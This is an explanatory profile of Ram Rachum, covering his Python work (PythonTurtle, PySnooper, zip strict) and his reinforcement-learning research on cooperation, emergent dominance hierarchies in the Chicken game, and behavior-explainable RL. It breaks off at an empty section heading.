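# Ram Rachum: from Python open-source developer to AI safety researcher

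## How did Ram Rachum go from Python development to AI research?

Ram Rachum is an Israeli software developer who became a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Python programmers know him for PySnooper, a small debugging tool he published in 2019. He left Google in March 2022 to do research full-time. He says he is based at the GOLD lab at Tufts University, which the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky leads. He now studies why agents trained by trial and error behave as they do.

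Most of the dates in Rachum's career come from his own slides, newsletters and interviews. His contributions to Python are easier to check because other developers' public arguments about them are still online.

In an interview for Trinket's *Ram Rachum and his PythonTurtle project*, Rachum said he took BASIC lessons in third grade and returned to programming after a long break in 2009, when he wanted to write physics simulations. He told the podcast host Tobias Macey in late 2019 that he chose Python because the investor Paul Graham had praised it in passing in an essay. He also told Macey that he had been a college student at the Technion, Israel's technical university in Haifa, but his own slides say he attended classes without enrolling. From 2009 on he worked as a freelancer and for companies of various sizes. He joined the financial technology company BlueVine in 2019 and later moved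 to Google. On the side he taught Python workshops and organized PyWeb-IL, a meeting every two months where volunteers from the Israeli Python community give talks. The Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the language, made him a Fellow for service to the community.

His first program with a wide audience was PythonTurtle, which he announced on a Python mailing list under his usual username, cool-RR (*Announcing PythonTurtle*, 2009). It teaches children to program by having them steer a turtle that draws lines on the screen, an idea from the older language LOGO. Python already came with a turtle module, but to use it a child had to install Python, open an editor and type an import command, and the turtle was shown as a triangle. Rachum supplied a single installer and a picture of an actual turtle. By his count, more than 100,000 people have downloaded it. He told Trinket that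 schools in several countries had written to him about it, and that he was pleased to learn Saudi Arabia had put it into its curriculum. He also wrote Combi, a more specialized package for combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and selections. The Israeli Python community's page *Ram Rachum* lists a talk he gave on it in February 2015.

### PySnooper

Rachum had always worked in a debugger, a program that pauses another program at a chosen line so that the programmer can look at its variables. When he began working at companies, he was surprised to find that most of his colleagues instead added print statements to their code, ran it and read the output. He came to see that they did this because code in a large company often runs on another machine, behind a build process that few people understand, and hardly anyone knows how to connect a debugger to it. Print statements work anywhere,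 but the programmer has to guess where to put them, and each wrong guess requires another build, which may take minutes.

PySnooper is a compromise between the two. The programmer adds one line above a function, a *decorator*, which in Python wraps a function in some extra behavior. Take a five-line function that adds up prices:

```python
import pysnooper

@pysnooper.snoop()
def total(prices):
    result = 0
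    for price in prices:
        result = result + price
    return result

total([3, 4])
```

Leaving out the time stamps, the path of the file and the closing line with the elapsed time, the output runs like this:

```
Starting var:.. prices = [3, 4]
call         4 def total(prices):
line         5     result = 0
New var:....... result = 0
line         6     for price in prices:
New var:....... price = 3
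line         7         result = result + price
Modified var:.. result = 3
line         6     for price in prices:
Modified var:.. price = 4
line         7         result = result + price
Modified var:.. result = 7
line         6     for price in prices:
line         8     return result
return       8     return result
Return value:.. 7
```

The numbers are line numbers in the file. Anyone who expected a different total can read down the list to find the step where `result` went wrong.

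PySnooper relies mostly on a feature of CPython, the standard implementation of Python. The feature, `sys.settrace`, lets a program register a *tracing function*, which Python then calls at every line, passing it the line number and the current variables. PySnooper's tracing function checks whether the line belongs to the function being debugged, compares the variables with their values at the previous call, and prints any changes, then the line itself. Python makes the call just before a line runs, so each line's effect appears one entry later. For example, `result = 3` appears below the addition that produced it. Options let the programmer send the output to a file, watch additional expressions, or follow the function's calls to other functions.

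Debuggers and test coverage tools use the same facility, which holds only one tracing function at a time, so turning on PySnooper turns off the debugger. Rachum therefore could not use the debugger, his favorite tool, while writing PySnooper. He used print statements instead, which he admitted to Macey was ironic. When he published PySnooper, he had not used it for his own work.

PySnooper spread within days. Rachum created the repository on 18 April 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *cool-RR/PySnooper*, and PyPI's *PySnooper*, the tool's page in Python's package index, links to discussions on Hacker News and Reddit from 22 April. It reached first place on Hacker News and then on the list of trending projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code. In the abstract of a conference talk, Rachum (2022), in *PySnooper*, called it "a huge hit overnight". He told Macey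 that he had written a short description around a situation every corporate programmer recognizes. He also recommended getting three or four friends to vote for a post in its first minutes, which he conceded was a kind of cheating. By the end of 2019 the project had almost 13,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. He thought the number absurd next to the roughly 30,000 he remembered for CPython or NumPy, which are much larger projects. He seems to have seen stars as a measure of attention more than of use, which is what they are.

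About 20 people had contributed code by then. The most active, Alex Hall, wanted more features than Rachum was willing to maintain, and started a separate version named snoop. Rachum thought most users copy the decorator from a colleague and never read about the options, so he kept PySnooper small and promised only maintenance. That maintenance continued until at least December 2024, when Python 3.13.1 came out, because the upload data for PySnooper 1.2.3, the latest version on PyPI, list that Python release. Star History's *cool-RR/PySnooper* showed 16,600 stars on 16 April 2026 and no new code that week.

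### Changes to Python itself

PySnooper led to one small contribution to CPython. Hall had improved the tool by using a lower-level way of setting the tracing function, an attribute named `f_trace`. Rachum could not find an explanation of it in Python's documentation, so he wrote one. *Mention frame.f_trace in sys.settrace docs* (Rachum, 2019) adds a passage that explains how to start tracing a function that is already running and warns that `sys.settrace` must be active first.

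A second contribution helps Python programmers catch a common mistake. The built-in function `zip` pairs up the items of two or more lists. If one list is shorter, `zip` stops there and drops the remaining items without raising an error. In April 2020, after spending some time debugging a problem of this kind, Rachum proposed on the mailing list Python-ideas (2020) a `strict=True` option that would raise an error instead. The thread drew over 100 replies. In *PEP 618*, Bucher (2020) turned the idea into a formal proposal, credited Rachum with both the idea and the name, and pointed out that the existing behavior had already caused a bug in Python's own standard library. Bucher wrote the patch, which went into Python 3.10. Its entry in Python's code history, *add strict parameter to zip()* (Bucher and Rachum, 2020), lists both as co-authors.

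The third went less smoothly. In January 2014 Rachum (2014) asked for methods to read or write a whole file in one line through `pathlib`, Python's module for file paths. One core developer objected that not every two-line function deserves a place in the standard library. Rachum listed a dozen existing methods that were just as trivial, and said he was sick of hearing lofty principles that Python itself ignored. Antoine Pitrou liked the idea but wanted four separate methods, for text and for raw bytes, with no option to append to a file. Rachum wrote patches, lost the argument over appending, and in March said he would rather drop the feature than add something nobody loved. Discussion resumed in September, when a user of the documentation tool Sphinx needed the feature. Brandl (2014), in *Added convenience methods*, then added it in Pitrou's form, which Rachum had said he would not enjoy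 using, and thanked Rachum and Christopher Welborn for the original patches. Python programmers now use `read_text` routinely.

He worked on other projects in the same way. In January 2020, he asked the developers of the web framework Django to link each error explicitly to the earlier error that caused it (Rachum, 2020, *Use "raise from" where appropriate, all over the codebase*). They had already accepted a smaller patch of his on the same issue.

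### The move to research

Rachum's interest in cooperation is older than any of this software. In *Using machine learning to understand our society*, he showed his audiences a timeline that begins in 2006, when he learned about repeated games from Robert Aumann, the Israeli game theorist who had shared the Nobel prize in economics the year before. In a repeated game, the same players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to how the others treated them earlier. From 2009 to 2011, Rachum ran experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of this kind. The next entry is 2019, when he ran his first experiments with several learning agents at once.

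In 2020 he built GridRoyale, which he presented to PyWeb-IL that November as a life simulation for exploring social dynamics. His slides included a version for the audience to play with in a browser, but no findings. In January 2021 he asked a mailing list of reinforcement learning researchers about work on social behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma (Rachum, 2021, *Research into social behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma?*). In one reply, the computer scientist Mirco Musolesi recommended a 2020 paper he wrote with Nicolas Anastassacos and Stephen Hailes on how cooperation emerges when agents choose their partners.

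That same month, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán began to mentor him. Duéñez-Guzmán had a doctorate in computer science and a background in biology, and was a staff research engineer on the team that studied groups of learning agents at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By Rachum's account, the mentoring consisted largely of reading papers that Duéñez-Guzmán kept sending him. The two used these papers to work out which questions were open and plan a first experiment small enough to attempt.

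Rachum meanwhile promoted the project much as he had promoted PySnooper. *First research update!* (Rachum, 2022) reports that he gave his talk seven times to Google offices around the world and that 2,300 employees watched it live. That newsletter, his first, went to the 114 Google employees who had signed up for it. He handed in his laptop and badge on 1 March 2022. He described his research after that as "full-time", but the biography printed with his conference talk that July still mentioned work for clients.

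### The problem that drew him in

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) means training a program by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The program, called the *agent*, observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, which is a number. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In his talk, Rachum contrasted this with supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for every example. An RL agent never sees a correct answer and has no guarantee that its action was good, but it can generate as much experience as it needs by playing against copies of itself.

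In *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL), several agents learn in the same environment and affect one another's rewards. Rachum's example was a self-driving car that shares the road with human drivers and a competitor's more aggressive cars. He wanted to build a simulated society whose agents would start out entirely selfish and learn to socialize without a script, forming and breaking up groups. He hoped to learn from it how people might cooperate on problems such as global warming, and to find a path to safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Existing work left him unsatisfied. In a famous hide-and-seek experiment, teams of agents had invented clever tactics, but the researchers had fixed the teams in advance and given each team a shared reward, so no agent could change sides. Rachum wanted agents that were imperfect team players, as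 people are.

Selfish agents tend to ruin what they share. Rachum illustrated this with apple trees that die if an agent picks too much. A single agent first wanders at random, then discovers apples and eats so many that the trees die. Eventually it learns to eat less and keep the trees alive. When several agents share the orchard, eating less no longer works, because the others take the apples an agent leaves and the trees die anyway.

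The Prisoner's Dilemma strips this down to a single choice. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. Rachum used these rewards:

| Your move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +1 | −2 |
| Defect | +2 | −1 |

At the start of training, both agents act roughly at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, defecting scores an average of (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5 a round, and cooperating scores (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Whatever the partner does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating in that round. So both agents learn to defect, and each ends up with −1 a round instead of the +1 they would get if both cooperated.

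Repeating the game changes the total rewards if the partner practices *reciprocity*, meaning that it treats others as they have treated it. The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player earns +1 every round, while someone who always defects earns +2 once and −1 from then on. The defector leads 2 to 1 after one round, but the cooperator leads 2 to 1 after two rounds and 10 to −7 after ten. The players must not know which round is the last, since a final defection goes unpunished. With these rewards, steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three.

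Learners don't get there because somebody has to cooperate first. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors loses 2 points in the first round of each match and 1 in every round after, so it always finishes a point behind them. Rachum called this a catch-22, in which the crowd crushes anyone who tries to be good. But in ten-round matches, tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection once just over one player in eighteen uses it, because two tit-for-tat players do so well together. Rachum noted that the first kind act can happen by chance, since learning agents explore at random, much as genes mutate. He put question marks on his diagram at the next step, where scattered acts of kindness would have to turn into lasting relationships. With Duéñez-Guzmán's help, he had narrowed his plan to this step, getting wholly selfish agents to reciprocate, and left the rest of society for later.

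Rachum wrote on one slide, with an asterisk, "No researcher has been able to get selfish agents to cooperate". He had warned his listeners that the talk was oversimplified and about 80 percent accurate, and this claim was inaccurate. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, had already studied self-interested agents at DeepMind whose level of cooperation depended on their environment and cognitive capacity. The paper that Musolesi had recommended to Rachum was an even stronger counterexample. Its agents pursued only their own reward, but they could choose whom to play with, and they learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with the rest.

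The clearest counterexample comes from *opponent shaping*, a family of methods in which an agent considers how its actions will change what the other agent learns. An ordinary RL agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the world. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues had each agent anticipate its partner's next learning step and adjust its policy accordingly. Two such agents, each still maximizing its own reward, learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while ordinary learners kept defecting. Rachum's plan was similar in that one agent would act against its instincts so that the other would come to do the same.

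It would have been accurate to claim, more narrowly, that ordinary selfish learners usually end up defecting against each other when they can't choose their partners or model how the others learn. The studies that achieved cooperation each added something to this setup, and many of them involved two players at a time. Cooperation is still hard to achieve in large groups, such as the society of many selfish learners that Rachum originally wanted to build. Chiva Gil, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, has more recently named large and diverse populations as one of the field's fundamental remaining challenges. She is working on it using indirect reciprocity, in which agents cooperate according to reputations that third parties assign.

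## What did his experiments on social behavior among agents show?

Rachum began this research with no academic post and no grant. In May 2022 he worried that his lack of credentials would count against him at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with $15 million for research on cooperation among AI systems. Everyone there seemed to have a doctorate, he wrote in his monthly newsletter, *Research update* (Rachum, 2022). On 7 September he asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $45,000 to cover six months. The fund refused two weeks later, saying it had too many applications to explain its decisions (Rachum, 2022, *Research update*, 1 October).

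After Rachum posted in a Facebook group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, David Manheim contacted him. Manheim had founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit that works on AI safety and pandemic preparedness. He invited Rachum to show a poster at a conference in Haifa that October, and it won the Outstanding Poster award. The same month, a foundation manager told Rachum to find an academic affiliation first, even an unpaid one, because readers might not take an "independent researcher" seriously. In *Research update*, Rachum (2022) asked his subscribers whether anyone could help him get one.

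By the following spring he had an affiliation and a sponsor, ALTER, which agreed to pay for six months of research. According to his site, the fellowship ran from April to October 2023. He had been looking for funding for a year, "burning through my savings at an alarming rate", as Rachum (2023) put it in *Research update*. When the fellowship ended, he went back to his savings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, gave him $3,000 in 2024 to travel to a conference. Rachum also lists Nonlinear, another AI safety nonprofit, among his supporters, but gives no amount. In January 2025, Rachum (2025) wrote in *Research update* that he had not made money in a long time and had just found a small freelance job.

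### Reuth Mirsky and the disobedient guide dog

The affiliation was with Bar-Ilan University, near Tel Aviv, where Reuth Mirsky then ran the GOLD (Goal Optimization using Learning and Decision-Making) lab. The lab's best-known project is Golda, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that the lab is turning into a guide dog for blind people, as Bar-Ilan University's *President's Report 2023* (2023) describes. Mirsky later moved to Tufts University in the United States, and Rachum remained an affiliate of the lab. The tie was loose, and he still appears as an independent researcher on his 2024 paper.

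Mirsky and several colleagues, including Peter Stone of the University of Texas, organized a workshop called Rebellion and Disobedience in AI (RaD-AI), about when and how an artificial agent should refuse an order, as a good guide dog does when its owner tries to step in front of a car. Rachum joined the organizing committee and co-chaired the workshop's meeting in London on 30 May 2023. He wrote that month that the preparations had taken more than six months, so he and Mirsky were probably working together by November 2022, within weeks of his appeal for an affiliation. The workshop has continued, and RaD-AI's *Second Call for Papers and Extended Deadline* announced another meeting for May 2026.

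### Small games

Rachum's early experiments were small, run on a desktop computer he had bought for them while he was learning to use RLlib, a free library of reinforcement learning algorithms. In one game, some agents earned points for staying close to others on a circular track. One of these pursuers ran past two nearby targets to chase a third that was worth the same. It had learned to chase that one early in training, and would have lost points at first if it had changed its habit. Rachum decided to study this behavior, which most researchers would try to fix, because people also settle into habits that are merely good enough, and societies still form.

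He isolated the effect in a game he called musical chairs. Five agents each choose one of five chairs. Each chair is worth one point, split among the agents who choose it. The agents cannot see one another and learn only their own scores. At first they scored 336 points out of a possible 500, the expected score for random choices, which fill 3.36 of the five chairs on average. By the end each agent had its own chair and the group scored 500. The rules don't assign chairs to agents, so who takes which chair is an arbitrary convention. It lasts because once one agent nearly always takes a particular chair, the others score more by choosing different ones.

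*Fruit Slots* (2022), the earliest paper on his site, belongs to the same period. Its subtitle is *Experimenting with an Autocurriculum of Implicit Communication in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Agents communicate implicitly when their ordinary moves carry information, without a separate message channel. In an *autocurriculum*, learning agents create a series of new challenges for one another, because each time one improves, the others have to adapt. The paper had little influence on his later work. Rachum's next paper does not cite it, and in 2023 he was still planning what he called his first full-length paper.

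The next paper, *Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023), grew out of the tug of war between a guide dog that will not move and an owner who cannot see why. (Yonatan Nakar, of Tel Aviv University, also worked on the 2024 paper.) The dog and owner want the same thing but have different information, and the owner may only be able to find out how serious the obstacle is by pushing harder and seeing whether the dog still resists.

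In the game, two agents must agree on one of two rewards, left or right, each worth between 0 and 10 points. Each agent sees only its own noisy estimate of each reward. If both choose the same side, both receive its true value and a new pair of rewards appears. If they disagree, both get nothing that turn and choose again. Suppose agent A's estimates are 7 for left and 4 for right, while agent B's are 2 and 9. Averaging the estimates gives 4.5 for left and 6.5 for right, so right is probably worth more. The agents cannot share their estimates, but B sees a wider gap between the rewards and so has more reason to hold out. If A takes B's persistence as a sign of that gap and gives in, both receive the reward that is probably larger.

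Rachum and his co-authors trained two agents, with separate networks, for 5,000 rounds of learning, then measured how likely an agent was to keep insisting on a side that looked 5 points better to it after zero to four turns of disagreement. The longer the disagreement had lasted, the more likely the agent was to yield. The researchers concluded that agents use a partner's stubbornness as a signal. But both agents had held out for the same number of turns, so the measurement does not separate the effect of the partner's stubbornness from that of the dispute's length. The agents may simply have learned to give up after a while. Their reward ended only slightly higher than it began. The researchers had also tried giving one agent better estimates than the other, hoping that the less informed agent would learn always to defer, but it did not.

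Rachum presented *Stubborn* at the RaD-AI workshop, but by April 2023 he had told his subscribers that the experiments no longer excited him much. Agents that always receive the same reward seemed to him like a hive mind. He wanted individuals with conflicts of interest, and he had already found a game with such conflicts.

### Chicken, and how a pecking order forms

The game is Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player chooses *hawk* (keep going) or *dove* (swerve). Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these rewards:

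| Your move | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | −2 |
| Hawk | +5 | −10 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but in Chicken the best move is the opposite of the opponent's. If the opponent plays hawk with probability *p*, dove (yielding) earns −2*p* on average and hawk earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5/13, about 38 percent, so hawk is the better move only against an opponent who plays hawk less often than that.

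Because of this threshold, small differences between agents grow into differences in rank. Untrained agents play hawk about half the time, so both members of a pair begin by learning to play dove more often. As they do, one agent's hawk rate happens to drop below 5/13 first. Its opponent then earns more by playing hawk than dove, and the more often the opponent plays hawk, the worse hawk becomes for the first agent compared with dove. Eventually one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove. Together they earn 3 points a round, the most any pair of moves can earn, but the dominant agent gets +5 and the subordinate −2.

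To study a group rather than a single pair, the researchers put six agents in an environment they called the Chicken Coop. In each episode, the program splits the agents into random pairs, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only its opponent's number. It has no memory of earlier rounds and does not see what happens in other pairs. Each agent has its own network, which learns by PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that keeps each adjustment to the policy small. The researchers trained 300 populations this way, and agents met only members of their own population during training. They counted one agent as dominant over another if, when the two met, it played hawk at a rate more than 55 percentage points higher than the other did.

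Co-author Bill Tomlinson, of the University of California, Irvine, had proposed years earlier that dominance hierarchies could help artificial agents negotiate and form alliances. Another co-author, Nitay Alon, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Mirsky's comments on the first few pages took two meetings, and Rachum's notes from them were almost as long as the draft. Early versions opened with a softer form of the sweeping claim from his talks, that researchers had not yet made learning agents cooperate without building in special rewards for it. Rachum (2023), in *Research update*, explained that he dropped the claim because it might offend people who believed they had succeeded, some of whom might review the paper.

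### What the 300 populations did

Agents in the sample populations settled into steady ranks. An agent that dominated three of its five opponents, for example, played hawk in about three fifths of its games. The agents' ranks varied from one population to the next. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times.

Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible hierarchies, and only 720 of them (about 2 percent) are free of cycles. If a separate coin toss settled each pair's contest, almost every population would have a cycle. The 5/13 threshold explains why each pair settles, but not why cycles are so rare. A likely reason is that each agent uses a single network against all five opponents, so an adjustment that makes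 it play hawk more against one of them also makes it play hawk more against the rest. Animals show a similar *winner effect*, in which winning one fight makes an individual more likely to win the next. Rachum and his co-authors mentioned this effect but did not test whether it explains their agents' behavior.

In Rachum's first runs, rank tended to follow the agents' numbers, with agent 0 on top in some runs and agent 5 in others. Colleagues correctly guessed that this happened because each network received its opponent's number as a single quantity. This made it easy to learn a rule such as "yield to low numbers", which produces a tidy order by itself. Rachum (2023) reported in *Research update* that when he gave the network a separate input for each opponent, the agents took longer to form an order, their numbers stopped mattering, and a cycle appeared.

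The published results seem free of this flaw. If the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared once each, the other 283 populations produced 231 different cycle-free orders. Drawing 283 times at random from the 720 possible orders would produce about 234 different ones on average. A strong pull toward numerical order would have produced many more repeats.

The next experiment tested whether agents need to know whom they are facing. The researchers replaced the opponent's number with a random one in 0% to 100% of episodes, in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each level. The gap between dominant and subordinate agents grew as agents saw the correct number more often. Since the researchers changed only the accuracy of this observation, the result is good evidence that recognizing the opponent causes the hierarchy to form. It also shows how much the hierarchy depends on that number, which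 was the only thing the agents could observe.

### Passing the order on

One experiment tested whether a hierarchy can persist when its members are replaced. The researchers trained ten populations until their hierarchies were stable. They then moved up to four experienced agents from one population into a new one, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and trained these newcomers. Each newcomer took the number of a missing agent, and the researchers checked whether the newcomers formed the same ranking as the agents they replaced.

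With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Four newcomers make six pairs, so typically about five of the six ended up in the old order.

The experienced agents pass the order on by playing as before, hawk against the numbers they used to dominate and dove against the numbers they used to yield to. A newcomer with a formerly high-ranking number meets two doves and learns to play hawk, while one with a low-ranking number meets two hawks and learns to yield. Both carry these habits into their games with other newcomers. In a hierarchy without cycles, newcomers can learn from this treatment only whether they belong above both experienced agents, between them or below them. If the newcomers sorted themselves perfectly into those three groups and ordered each group at random, the median would be five pairs out of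 six. The reported figure is close to that, so the newcomers seem to have learned nearly everything they could from two agents' behavior.

Rachum and his co-authors suggested that the newcomers could train a third population, and so on indefinitely, so that the hierarchy would no longer depend on any particular agents. They did not test such a chain, and copying errors could build up from one population to the next.

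### Testing the claims

Rachum and colleagues wrote that their agents "invent, learn, enforce, and transmit" a dominance hierarchy. Of the four verbs, "enforce" fits the agents' behavior least well. A subordinate that plays hawk against a dominant agent loses 10 points and learns from the loss to stop, but the dominant agent would have played hawk anyway. People who enforce a norm usually know that someone has broken it and choose to take a loss in order to punish them. The dominant agent sees no earlier moves, so it cannot know that the other agent has defied the hierarchy, and it never chooses to take a loss to punish it.

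The experiment did not produce the reciprocity that Rachum had set out to find, because agents without memory cannot repay a kindness or an injury. Two such agents also cannot take turns playing hawk, which would earn each of them an average of 1.5 points a round. Instead, the agents learned to avoid damaging fights by letting the same agent in each pair win every time. This is a form of coordination between selfish learners, and the experiment involved more than two of them, unlike much of the earlier work. However, the lowest-ranked agent loses 2 points in every round it plays.

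The comparison with animals is loose. The team compared plots of its results by eye with plots of data on 14 groups of four hens and 20 groups of twelve male mice. For the mice, they trained 30 new populations of twelve agents and chose the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network, to make the results as similar as possible to the mouse data. Some of the similarity therefore comes from that choice. In both agents and animals, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. Cycles scattered at random would produce the same pattern, because a cycle among three neighboring ranks can include a middle rank in three ways but the top rank in only one.

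The hierarchies also became unstable at higher learning rates. In one of Rachum's early runs, agent 5 lost the top rank to agent 4, which soon lost it to agent 1. The paper compares this to the rank changes biologists observe in animal groups. The stability of the main result therefore depends on a setting the experimenters chose. They used only PPO, so that differences between algorithms would not confound the result, and left other algorithms to future work.

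The biologist Olof Leimar had already obtained similar hierarchies among learning agents in 2021, with a model designed to imitate real animals. Rachum and his co-authors acknowledged this and presented their contribution as a simpler way to produce hierarchies, using only a one-round game and an off-the-shelf algorithm. The experiments support that claim well. Among the extensions they had not tried, Rachum and his co-authors listed testing whether hierarchies would form, or be useful, among agents that also have to work together.

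### Publication and the next proposal

Rachum had hoped to finish the paper in August 2023, then aimed for the October deadline of AAMAS, the main international conference on multi-agent systems. The conference accepted an extended abstract of the paper by Rachum and colleagues for its May 2024 meeting in Auckland, where he was to present it as a poster. Two workshops held alongside the conference, ALA and COINE, accepted the work for short talks. The team released the full paper in 2024 and made the code for the Chicken Coop free to use. Rachum presented the work again at the Israeli conference IDSAI in January 2025.

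The original abstract gave AI safety as the motive for the research. His co-authors found this surprising and unclear, so he removed it and planned a separate paper on why social agents might be easier to understand and correct. He then sent a grant proposal based on that idea, *Opponent Shaping for AI Interpretability and Corrigibility*, to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity he had felt unready to approach two years earlier. It turned him down in the spring of 2024. The reviewers liked the application's thoroughness but thought it used groups of agents to address an important problem about single agents, which was outside the foundation's mission. In *Research update*, Rachum (2024) called this fair.

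## Why did he turn to explaining what agents learn, and what has he produced?

Rachum turned to explaining what agents learn because his own did not reciprocate and he did not know why. After the grant rejection, he had kept trying to get selfish agents to form teams. By January 2025 he had devised two measures of team formation, which he called a partial success. That May he took the work to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, as an intern.

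When Rachum applied to CHAI, it offered applicants three programming tests, and he picked the one it described as the hardest. He was sure he had failed, so he withdrew. Three days later, Rachum told his subscribers, CHAI wrote that he had passed and that a mentor wanted to interview him. The mentor was Cameron Allen, a postdoctoral researcher who works with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. CHAI's *Our People* page gives Allen's main expertise as reinforcement learning and planning, and lists interpretability among his interests.

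Unlike many of the 20 other interns, Rachum worked alone rather than in a team, because he likes to make all the decisions about his research himself. He wrote in June that he had spent his first month on oscillations in how often his agents cooperated. The agents were not behaving reciprocally, and he could not tell whether the environment gave them too little reason to be nice to one another or something else was wrong. To find out, he developed a technique that identifies the moments in training that did most to encourage a behavior, using a number the user supplies to measure that behavior. He first called it "breakdown and steerage" and later Experience Breakdown. By September 2025, it had replaced social behavior as his main project.

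Rachum says the technique worked in those experiments. The paper that grew out of it contains no results from that summer, so his account is the only evidence.

He wanted to demonstrate it on something more impressive, and chose language models. He planned to find out which training data make a model sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. For practice, he trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, with a reward for using many different words that start with S. The reward climbed, crashed after about 300 rounds of training, and then recovered. Even at the first peak, the sentences made no sense, and Rachum said he did not fully understand the crash or the recovery. The paper used a driving simulation instead.

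From October 2025, Rachum paid for his research with part-time freelance work evaluating AI models for the safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. He reports that this work made him a co-author of the paper *LinuxArena* (2026).

### Why does my robot limp?

*Explainable reinforcement learning* (XRL) is the study of how to explain why an agent trained by reinforcement learning acts as it does. Rachum had built his technique without knowing the field. When he began reading its surveys, he expected to find that somebody had already done the same work. Instead, he became convinced that XRL offered no way even to pose his question, and he rebuilt the paper around that gap in a sprint of about seven weeks.

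The result is a paper by Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, short for Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning. Yotam Amitai had already worked on tools for explaining agents. The other authors are Allen and two of Rachum's earlier co-authors, Mirsky and Nakar. They pooled three surveys of XRL and sorted the methods by what each one explains. Applied to a robot that should walk straight but limps, the five groups answer questions like these:

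| What the method explains | Question it answers about the robot | Papers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did it move its left leg that way at this moment? | 105 |
| One trajectory (the course of one episode) | Which moments of this walk decided how it ended? | 11 |
| The whole policy | How does it choose its actions in general? | 192 |
| The objective | What is it optimizing? | 3 |
| The learning process | How did its policy come to be as it is? | 17 |

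None of these questions is "why does the robot limp?" Each movement in a limp may make sense given the one before it, and an explanation of one bad step may not hold for the next. Pointing at a step also doesn't show what is odd about it. Rachum compared this to asking a man why he punched someone and hearing that he had no room to kick. An explanation of the whole policy is too broad, because it also covers everything the robot does well.

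The paper's best example is a music recommender that works well except that it answers one request in ten with "The Final Countdown". There is nothing wrong with playing the song once, so explaining any single choice of it is useless, and the explanation needs to cover why the recommender chooses it so often.

Another of its examples is weaker. The paper describes warehouse robots that "play chicken", racing toward each other and swerving at the last moment, as a case of unwanted behavior. But the news story it cites quotes a man who says "we basically play chicken with them", which sounds like a design decision rather than something the robots learned by accident.

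An engineer could explain a hundred limping steps one at a time and average the results, and the paper proposes something close to this. The paper adds the requirement that she state in advance which actions, in which situations, count as the limp.

### Turning a behavior into a number

A *behavior measure* is any function *m*: Π → ℝ that takes a policy from the set of possible policies Π and returns a real number. The more strongly the policy shows the behavior, the higher the number. Rachum and colleagues took the idea from evolutionary computation, where researchers use such functions to search for policies that behave differently from one another. Rachum and colleagues instead try to explain the number itself, which is the new part of their approach.

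For reciprocity in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the measure is the average probability that the agent copies its opponent's last move. Suppose the agent sees only the two previous moves, its own and its opponent's. There are then four possible observations, and an invented agent might respond to them like this:

| Agent's last move | Opponent's last move | Chance agent cooperates | Chance agent copies opponent |
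|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average of the last column is 3.0/4, so *m* = 0.75. Tit-for-tat scores 1.

In the paper's examples, a score of 0 is supposed to mean that the behavior is absent, but an agent that always defects scores 0.5 here, because its move matches the opponent's in the two rows where the opponent defected. An agent that always cooperates, or flips a coin, also scores 0.5. If three of the four observations showed a cooperating opponent, the agent that always cooperates would score 0.75 without reciprocating.

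The paper also describes contrastive measures, which avoid this. One kind subtracts the probability of an action in one situation from its probability in another. For the first two rows of the table, this gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Any agent that ignores its opponent gets 0.

All the paper's examples use only the agent's probabilities of acting, never the consequences. Its measure of tailgating, for instance, is the probability that a car close behind another one does anything except slow down, whether or not a crash follows. This makes a measure cheap to compute, since nobody has to run the simulation. It also makes it possible to calculate how the number would respond to a small change in the agent's network, which the next step requires. (The formal definition is looser than the examples. Average reward is also a number that depends on the policy, so it qualifies as a behavior measure too.)

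### Tracing a behavior back to training

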